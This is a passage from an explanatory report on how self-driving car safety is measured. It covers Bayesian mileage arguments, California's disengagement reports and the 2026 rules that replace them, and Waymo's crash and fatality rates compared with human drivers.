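| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% therefore needs about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock require, and one who starts at 95% needs none. This reduction comes entirely from the belief that the car is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver, which the assessor must justify before the car has driven on a public road. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than ε, because the partial prior gives no reason to believe one.

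The method also covers tests in which people die. If one person dies, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% of the probability at the floor, the lowest death rate allowed. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it is very strong evidence against it. For the same claim and the same 90% starting confidence, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. That figure assumes a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, and with a floor of one per 10¹² miles it would be about 920 million. Zhao and colleagues would estimate the floor from accident statistics, but Americans would take over 300 years to drive 10¹⁵ miles.

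An assessment meant to be conservative can still be too optimistic. The worst prior for judging whether the failure rate is below p is not the worst for predicting the average rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other leads to unjustified optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with driving logs. If a log records that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a cautious use of the log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

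### Carrying the record over to a new version

A death would probably force the company to redesign the car, and Zhao and colleagues note that this could make the earlier data obsolete. Developers also update their cars even when no one has been killed. Templeton argues that a new version is very similar to the last, so testing the old version still provides some evidence about the new one. The 2020 extension of conservative Bayesian inference gives a way to calculate how much evidence it provides.

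The assessor adds one more partial belief, which is the confidence that the new version is no more deadly than the old one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. To make the same claim for the new version, the company needs the following:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
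|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor starts with a weaker belief about its safety. The assessor began the old version's tests 90% sure that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers. For the new version, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

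Beyond a certain point, a longer failure-free record for the old version increases the number of miles the new version needs. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the new version just misses the target. More failure-free miles by the old version don't rule this out, but they make every other possibility slightly less probable, so the worst case becomes more probable.

The same mathematics applies when the car stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. With that confidence, 1,000 winter situations without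 a failure count as about 120 in summer. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is at least as safe.

So Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are too strict when they say that any change resets the mileage count to zero. Still, if confidence in an update drops from 99% to 80%, the required mileage rises ninefold. The developer also needs evidence for that confidence from a source other than the old version's record, and such evidence is especially hard to find after retraining.

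### Claiming safety for a few months at a time

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident becomes unacceptable. This is a more modest goal than establishing a failure rate for all future driving. Each period without an accident then supports a claim about the next, as in Rushby and colleagues' account of new aircraft entering service. Bishop and colleagues call this "bootstrapping" because a little confidence is enough to allow some driving, and driving without an accident builds the confidence to allow more.

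The calculation uses Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case prediction from p_nf, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If the software does have faults and fails often, it would probably have failed already. If it fails extremely rarely, it will probably get through the next few months as well. The assessor therefore assumes the most dangerous failure rate, which lies between these two. The assessor's confidence then depends only on p_nf and the ratio of future to past driving. For p_nf = 0.9, the assessor can be 94% confident that a fleet with a clean record will drive another five times the distance it has already driven without an accident.

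Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future operation that still meets the required confidence. The table shows what a 95% requirement takes:

| Horizon, as a multiple of past driving | p_nf needed | Horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.41 × the time so far |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 × |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.45 × |
| 10 | 0.93 | 2.32 × |
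| 100 | 0.95 | 9.05 × |

With a horizon of 5, driving without an accident justifies five times as much further driving, so two months without an accident justify another ten if the fleet's size is fixed. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner because it drives more each month. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so the fleet reaches six times its original total in only √6 ≈ 2.45 times as long. After one year without an accident, the horizon extends about another year and a half.

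A company can therefore control its risk by choosing how fast it adds vehicles. In one example, five vehicles operate for two years, and then a factory starts adding ten a month. The horizon immediately falls to ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month in the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

This version of the method suits a truck in a mine or a driverless metro train, where a simple safety monitor might be free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident of that for cars on public roads. They suggest an approximation for early tests. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the tests will pass without an accident. The cars can then drive three times as far as they have already driven. One car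 can drive for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after. If there have been no accidents, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, the approximation holds for about the first million kilometres.

After that, even an acceptably safe car can cause a problem for the method, because a single accident destroys all the confidence built up by the clean record. That loss is appropriate if the accident happens very early. But a car that exactly meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first 10 million, and a 50% chance by about 70 million. An accident in that period could be bad luck or a sign that the car is far worse than its makers believed, and Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot yet distinguish between the two. Over a much longer distance, there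 are enough accidents to measure the rate with ordinary statistics, provided that the rate stays stable.

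## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Crashes are too rare to reveal much about a small test fleet, so people who wanted to judge self-driving cars turned to disengagements, which happen far more often. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during a road test, made by the test driver or by the system. California began requiring companies to report their disengagements in 2014, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports every year. In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that no longer use the measure.

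### What companies had to report

Each year, companies had to report how far their test cars had driven themselves and every time the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), a press release on the latest reports, companies did not have to include simulation, private roads, other states or simpler driver-assistance systems. They also did not have to report disengagements by cars with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so the record no longer included a company's miles once its cars moved from testing to carrying customers.

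*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) is the largest early study of the reports. It covers 144 cars from 12 companies, which drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode between September 2014 and November 2016. They had 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements, or one disengagement every 210 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, so these cars disengaged about 2,500 times as often as people crash.

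Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reported 174 disengagements in 3.3 million test miles in 2025, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about six reported crashes and most likely no deaths.

The usual way to present the result was as miles per disengagement, where a higher number looks better. Some of the best-known figures are these (reporting years run from December to November):

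| Company | Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2019 | 12,221 |
| Apple | 2020 | 144 |
| Waymo | 2020 | 29,945 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 646 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 60,682 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that was opposing Uber's ballot measure to limit the company's liability for crashes. The group claims in its full headline that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles unaided, which treats an average as a maximum. If disengagements occur at random and average one every 646 miles, about a third of the gaps between them are longer than 700 miles. Zoox's figure rests on only 20 disengagements, so the true average could be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles.

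The California DMV says in both *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and its 2026 release that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing one company with another.

### From disengagements to crashes

A disengagement usually harms nobody. Anyone who uses the count as evidence of safety needs a second number as well:

crashes per mile = disengagements per mile × the chance that each would have become a crash

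Suppose car A disengages once every 10,000 miles, and 1 in 100 of its disengagements would have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over. Car B disengages once every 1,000 miles, but only 1 in 10,000 of them would have ended in a crash.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each would have become a crash | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
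| Crashes in 10 million miles without a driver | 10 | 1 |

Car B disengages ten times as often as car A but has a tenth of its crash risk, so ranking them by miles per disengagement would wrongly make car A look safer.

The formula also covers only the crashes that a takeover would have prevented. There is no disengagement to count if neither the driver nor the system notices the danger, or if another car hits a self-driving car that is behaving normally. Those crashes have to be added separately.

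### Replaying the takeover

Companies estimate the second factor by replaying disengagements in simulation. A test car records what its sensors detect and what its software plans to do. Engineers load the recording into a simulator, start the simulation shortly before the driver took over, and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car hits something, they count the disengagement as a crash that the driver prevented.

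The recording is a reliable guide only up to the takeover. After that, everyone nearby was reacting to the human driver, so the engineers need a model of how they would have reacted to the software. If the simulated drivers brake more promptly than real ones, the simulation will show near misses where there would have been some crashes. In one case described by Banerjee and colleagues, a pedestrian stepped into a junction in Mountain View, and a Waymo prototype decided to give way but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind ran into the back of the prototype. To simulate this event without the takeover, an engineer must decide when the software would have braked and whether the car behind would still have hit the prototype.

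Even a perfect simulator would not reduce the number of miles needed. Suppose a company drives M miles with D disengagements, replays them all and finds that none would have caused a crash. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the second factor is 3/D. The first factor is D/M, so the bound on the crash rate is

(D/M) × (3/D) = 3/M.

The number of disengagements cancels out, so the result is the same as if the cars had driven M miles without a safety driver and without a crash. The calculation is still useful because it lets a company learn from supervised miles, where the driver would have prevented most crashes. But to support the claim that car B crashes no more than once in ten million miles, its maker would need 30 million miles of testing and 30,000 harmless disengagements.

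The proxy reduces the miles a company must drive only if the company takes the second factor from somewhere else, such as the record of an earlier version. It could then measure the new version's disengagement rate in a few weeks and multiply it by that factor. This assumes the new version's disengagements are as dangerous, on average, as the old version's. The assumption tends to fail when the engineering is good, because developers have good reason to fix the most dangerous faults first.

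Borrowing the factor from another company is riskier still. Banerjee and colleagues had no simulation results, so they used the number of disengagements that each company reported for every actual crash:

| Company | Crashes | Disengagements per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 | 18 |
| GM Cruise | 14 | 20 |
| Nissan | 1 | 135 |
| Delphi | 1 | 572 |

The figures for Nissan and Delphi are each based on one crash, but chance does not explain the whole spread. At Waymo's ratio of crashes to disengagements, Delphi would have had about 30 crashes. Using one company's ratio to estimate the other's crash rate from its disengagements could therefore give a result that is wrong by a factor of 30.

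These ratios are also a poor substitute for the second factor, which is how often a crash would have occurred without the trained driver at the wheel. They measure how often one occurred despite the driver.

Banerjee and colleagues then estimated crash rates by dividing the disengagement rate of each company's median car by this ratio. For GM Cruise, this gave a crash about every 113 miles, but their data included 14 crashes in 10,015 miles, or one every 715 miles. The formula works only with the average rate for the whole fleet, which can be far from the median when some cars disengage much more than others.

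### Who took over, and why

In the reports for 2022 and 2023, test drivers initiated 86% of disengagements. Most of the count therefore reflected the drivers' decisions, which depended on their training, nerves and employers' instructions as well as on the software.

The early reports were less uniform. Volkswagen attributed all its disengagements to the system, while Waymo's were split almost evenly between system and driver. Bosch and GM Cruise reported all of theirs as planned tests, which Banerjee and colleagues took to mean that the disengagements had arisen naturally during tests the companies had planned. Each company used its own format and could decide for itself what counted as a technology "failure" or as necessary for "safe" operation. Banerjee and colleagues thought this could lead to underreporting, but they could not estimate how much.

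They also used software to sort the disengagements by cause, based on key phrases in the companies' descriptions, and attributed 64% to the learned parts of the system. About 44% of the total involved perception, such as missing a traffic light or a lane marking, and about 20% involved planning and control. Most of the rest were ordinary computer faults, such as frozen programs and failed sensors. In most disengagements, then, the software was running normally but made a mistaken judgement.

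A disengagement description written for the DMV seldom shows how dangerous the mistake was. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*, had the full logs of their own test vehicle, a Volkswagen van running open-source driving software. The van had 30 disengagements over 26 rides covering 236 km in ordinary German traffic. An expert reviewed the recordings and graded each disengagement.

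In six cases the van was driving safely and legally, and the driver did not need to intervene. Five of these happened as the van approached an object it had already detected. In eight more, the van had stopped safely but could not find a way to continue, usually because of parked vehicles in its lane. Three takeovers prevented only a traffic violation at a red light. That leaves at most 13 takeovers in which anyone could have been in physical danger. In two of those, the connection between the software and the vehicle failed during a turn, and the van nearly left the road.

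A simple count weights all 30 events equally. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are subjective and that they worked from recordings without asking the drivers why they intervened. Still, a more trusting driver could have reduced the count by a fifth with the same software.

### Late takeovers and easy routes

A company looks better when it reports fewer disengagements, so it has a reason to let its drivers wait before taking over. Suppose that in 100,000 miles there are 100 moments that would worry an attentive driver, and that the car would cope with 90 of them. A driver who takes over every time records 1,000 miles per disengagement, while one who waits to see whether the car copes records 10,000. The second driver's result is ten times better, but the test is more dangerous because that driver has less time to react in the 10 moments the car can't handle.

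Drivers may also come to react more slowly without anyone telling them to wait. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers' reaction times rose as their companies' cars covered more miles. The correlations were weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz), but they fit the common worry that people pay less attention to a machine they seldom have to correct. If drivers also notice fewer of the car's mistakes, the disengagement rate will fall faster than the software improves.

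A company can also raise its miles per disengagement by testing on quiet roads in good weather, while moving to a harder city or testing at night can sharply lower it. Not every company recorded the conditions, so outsiders could not correct for them. Road tests are meant to find faults while a driver is there to deal with them, but a company that looks for difficult situations will have more disengagements to report.

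All this makes the fall in Nuro's miles per disengagement hard to interpret. At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in the 157,561 miles it drove in 2025, but it had 244. That difference is far too large to be chance. The software may have got worse, the tests may have got harder or the drivers may have become more cautious, and the total doesn't show which. Waymo's miles per disengagement in 2025 were also well below their 2020 level, but its cars, software and test programmes were different.

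### The case for keeping it

Despite its faults, the disengagement rate was the only public figure available across companies. Banerjee and colleagues knew of no other public dataset on failures of self-driving cars. Companies could choose to publish only flattering statistics elsewhere, but California required those testing there to report their disengagements every year, including the bad years. Consumer Watchdog depended on that rule for the figures that Nuro complained about.

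Very large differences in disengagement rates probably did reflect real differences between systems. In 2020 Waymo's cars went about 200 times as far between disengagements as Apple's. Cautious drivers and hard routes might explain a factor of three, but they are unlikely to explain all of a factor of 200. Frequent disengagements are also a problem for a car meant to operate without a driver, because it may block the road each time its system disengages. A high rate was therefore stronger evidence that a car was not ready than a low rate was that it was ready. Cruise had one of the lowest rates in 2019, but in 2023 one of its driverless cars seriously injured a pedestrian.

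Disengagement rates are also more useful for tracking one company over time, as long as its routes and its instructions to drivers stay much the same. In the early data, the rates fell steadily as companies drove more miles, and at some companies the median car improved tenfold in three years.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV announced its new regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why it dropped disengagement reporting. The industry collectively opposed expanding the reporting, and companies argued that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that do not indicate a failure. The DMV agreed and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

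The adopted text for test vehicles, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, replaces the single count with several measures:

| Measure | What the company must report | Which tests |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, with the time, place and cause | With a driver |
| Immobilisations | Each time a driverless car gets stuck and a person has to intervene, with how long it stood there, who moved it and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks | Driverless |
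| Hard braking | Each time the system cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both |
| Distance | The miles each car drives in autonomous mode | Both |
| Crashes | The full crash report that the company owes the federal road safety regulator, even if that regulator later drops its own requirement | Both |
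| Traffic violations | Any notice from a police officer, within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent | Both |

Police could issue these notices from 1 July 2026. The regulations took effect on 28 April, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a notice from a German testing company. Companies had to start reporting failures, immobilisations, braking and distance 120 days later, on 26 August, and must now do so every month instead of once a year. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains separate rules for cars in commercial service.

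The system-failure measure is the direct successor to disengagements. It excludes takeovers by overcautious drivers, which removes much of the incentive to intervene late. Companies must also report a failure even if their simulations predict it would have ended harmlessly.

But the company still decides whether a takeover was a response to a failure. The definition of a failure, a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", fits a broken sensor well. It less clearly fits a single wrong guess about what a pedestrian will do, made by software that is otherwise working. The definition also covers "degraded" performance, and the reporting form has a category for software issues, so the new count will depend heavily on how companies and the DMV read the definition. A narrow reading could exclude many of the perception and planning errors that dominated the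 early reports.

Reporting hard braking requires less judgement, because the car's instruments determine whether an event qualifies. The DMV raised the threshold after companies objected that an earlier draft would count sensible, harmless braking. Hard braking is still a proxy, and the two-factor formula applies to it as well, since a sharp stop may be the right response to a child in the road. But here companies must report some of the information needed to judge the danger: what object the system identified as the reason for braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second is two seconds from impact. The report will also show whether the system braked for no recognised object. The measure cannot reveal cases in which the system never detects an obstacle and so doesn't brake.

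The new rules also require a company's cars to complete 50,000 test miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before the company can move from tests with a driver to driverless tests, and again before commercial service. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 miles, a limit about 30 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. So the DMV also requires applicants for driverless testing to describe their safety case. As the fleets grow, the monthly reports of crashes and miles should allow the DMV to calculate crash rates directly.

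## Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

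| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences on Waymo's page.)

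The comparison of Waymo's crash rate with human drivers' is probably the strongest case anyone has made for a learned system's safety from a measured failure rate. The miles come from ordinary service, so they match the operational profile in the cities Waymo serves, and no safety driver is present to prevent crashes. Federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human crash rate is harder to measure, because nobody records human driving as thoroughly as Waymo's sensors record its cars.

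Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Kusano and colleagues reported in 2024 that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second paper, in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's page no longer shows the comparison for police-reported crashes, although the data can still be downloaded. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that Californian police records miss many crashes without injuries.

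### Building the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of traffic in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use.

The comparison counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A Waymo that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. American police reports average about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they do when measured the same way as Waymo.

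Waymo then adjusts for crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so the 82% reduction in airbag crashes does not depend on this estimate.

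Finally, Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Passengers mostly want to travel in dense districts, where people crash more often, so Waymo gives those districts more weight in the benchmark. When it introduced this adjustment in 2024, the benchmark injury rate for human drivers rose from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles (29%).

Removing these steps from the June 2026 figures shows how much each contributes. The calculation assumes that the 29% effect of location still holds.

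| Benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the adjustment for location | 2.92 | 77% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Without either | 1.98 | 66% |
| Counting crashes instead of vehicles | 2.09 | 68% |

The last row is a mistake and the others are debatable choices, but Waymo has far fewer injury crashes in every row.

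The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo's driverless cars have driven too few freeway miles. Until recently, freeways were outside the cars' operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they are meant to drive). Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so adding them to the human benchmark would make human drivers look safer. In the insurance institute's study described below, 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on freeways. If freeways carried 40% of the traffic, including them would lower the human crash rate by 23%, and the study's estimate of Waymo's reduction would fall from 68% to 59%. Leaving freeways out is fairer, but the result then applies only to surface streets.

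Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving remain in the comparison because nobody has the data to adjust for them. For example, people crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because official traffic estimates are annual averages. If its cars do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the comparison understates how safe they are relative to human drivers.

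### The insurance institute's study

Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human count. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), leaves the human count unchanged and instead removes the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. The IIHS is a research body funded by American car insurers.

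Three researchers collected every crash that self-driving car companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or the incident did not amount to a crash. For the other 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and usually no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until all three agreed.

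That left 64 crashes in 49.957 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends heavily on the authors' judgements:

| Which driverless Waymo crashes count | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
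|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the first exclusions | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would, or might, have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Counting every scrape would therefore make Waymo look much worse than human drivers. But the two rates would be equal only if ordinary drivers would have reported 139 of the 308 crashes that Teoh and colleagues excluded, and the federal data suggest a much lower number. Across all companies, the police were involved in some way in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. If those percentages hold for driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 crashes, and counting only those would still put Waymo's crash rate 59% below that of human drivers.

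The two studies can also be checked against each other. The first column of figures below shows the human injury rate that Teoh and colleagues found in each city, and the next shows that rate divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
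| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for almost the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. Much of that gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city. Waymo's choice seems closer to the driving its cars did, but itaffects the overall result a great deal, because San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 73%.

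Waymo's full injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the lower human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found across the four cities, even with no correction for unreported crashes. This comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo, so the evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 82%.

### A confidence interval

The IIHS counts are enough to calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two crash rates. Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, and human drivers had 901,525 in 221,992 million:

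ratio = (64 / 49.957) / (901,525 / 221,992) = 0.315

For counts of this size, the logarithm of the ratio varies by chance with a standard error of

√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125.

The 95% limits come from dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), which is 1.28. They are 0.25 and 0.40, the same as in the paper, so Waymo's crash rate was between 60% and 75% lower than the human rate. The human term under the square root is negligible, so nearly all the random uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, and adding more human driving data would not narrow the interval.

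Applying the same method to the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's page gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. This interval accounts only for chance. Removing both adjustments from the benchmark lowered the estimate to 66%, well below the interval, so the interval understates the full uncertainty.

Three serious crashes are too few for this approximation. The exact limits for a count of three are 0.62 and 8.77, so with 58 crashes expected, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and lists it as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. An earlier edition of the page, with data to December 2025, reported 92% fewer serious crashes, or 35 fewer, which also implies three. The next 100 million miles apparently added none, though late police reports might partly explain that.

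### Fault and empty cars

All these figures include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews descriptions of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The only case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might have been partly to blame was a collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica.

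Counting every crash still makes sense, because a car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind without being legally at fault, and a count of only at-fault crashes would miss the problem. But the full count also includes crashes that other drivers cause, which limits how far software improvements can reduce the rate. Waymo's page shows 96% fewer injury crashes than expected between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions.

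Waymo's crash count and the police records both leave out vehicles that made no contact in a crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people complained of back pain. The crash does not count against Waymo because no vehicle touched its car. Only two of the 78 crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, so the rule hardly changes the total, but it could hide a fault specific to driverless cars.

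A driverless car can also travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with empty Waymos involved only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied ones. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from empty seats rather than better driving. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same percentage as injury crashes.

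The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a lower crash rate does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

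### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's test requires 275 million miles without a death. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would have passed that distance in July 2026, but at least one death has occurred over those miles.

In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. NBC Bay Area's Bigad Shaban reported it as the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026, and no Waymo was considered at fault in any of them. In the third, in Dallas on 7 August, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies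 after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Anyone who leaves these deaths out because the Waymo car was not at fault must also adjust the human death rate, which includes crashes where the driver did nothing wrong. That would lower the human rate and increase the distance Waymo has to drive. If the deaths stay in, the zero-failure formula no longer applies, because it gives the chance of seeing no deaths.

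Waymo needs the bounds for one or more failures instead, together with a human rate that counts the same thing. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because they counted deaths, while this figure counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. To show at 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet would need these distances:

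| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

Two of the three fatal crashes happened before the end of June, by which time Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths. The Dallas crash then raised the distance needed to meet that threshold to 352 million miles.

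### Averaging over versions and cities

The 271.3 million miles cover every software version that Waymo has used without a driver since 2020. The overall rate is an average weighted by miles, and it describes the current version only if the versions are about equally safe or the newer ones are safer. Waymo argues that dividing the record would leave too few crashes to analyse. It adds that safety researchers often pool different products, as in studies of automatic braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure a technology's past record, but it gives weaker evidence about the safety of the version passengers will ride in next.

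A bad update could easily go unnoticed in Waymo's overall crash rate. Waymo drives about 4 million miles and has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update tripled the injury crash rate for a week, the overall rate would rise by only about 3%. If an update doubled the rate for a month, somebody looking at that month alone would probably notice, because there would be about 23 injury crashes instead of 11. A 20% increase would take about nine months to distinguish from chance, and Waymo might have changed the software again by then. Serious crashes have averaged one in 90 million miles, so even a doubling would take years to detect at Waymo's current mileage.

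Waymo uses its safety case, not the crash rate, to decide whether to approve each new software version. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process worked.

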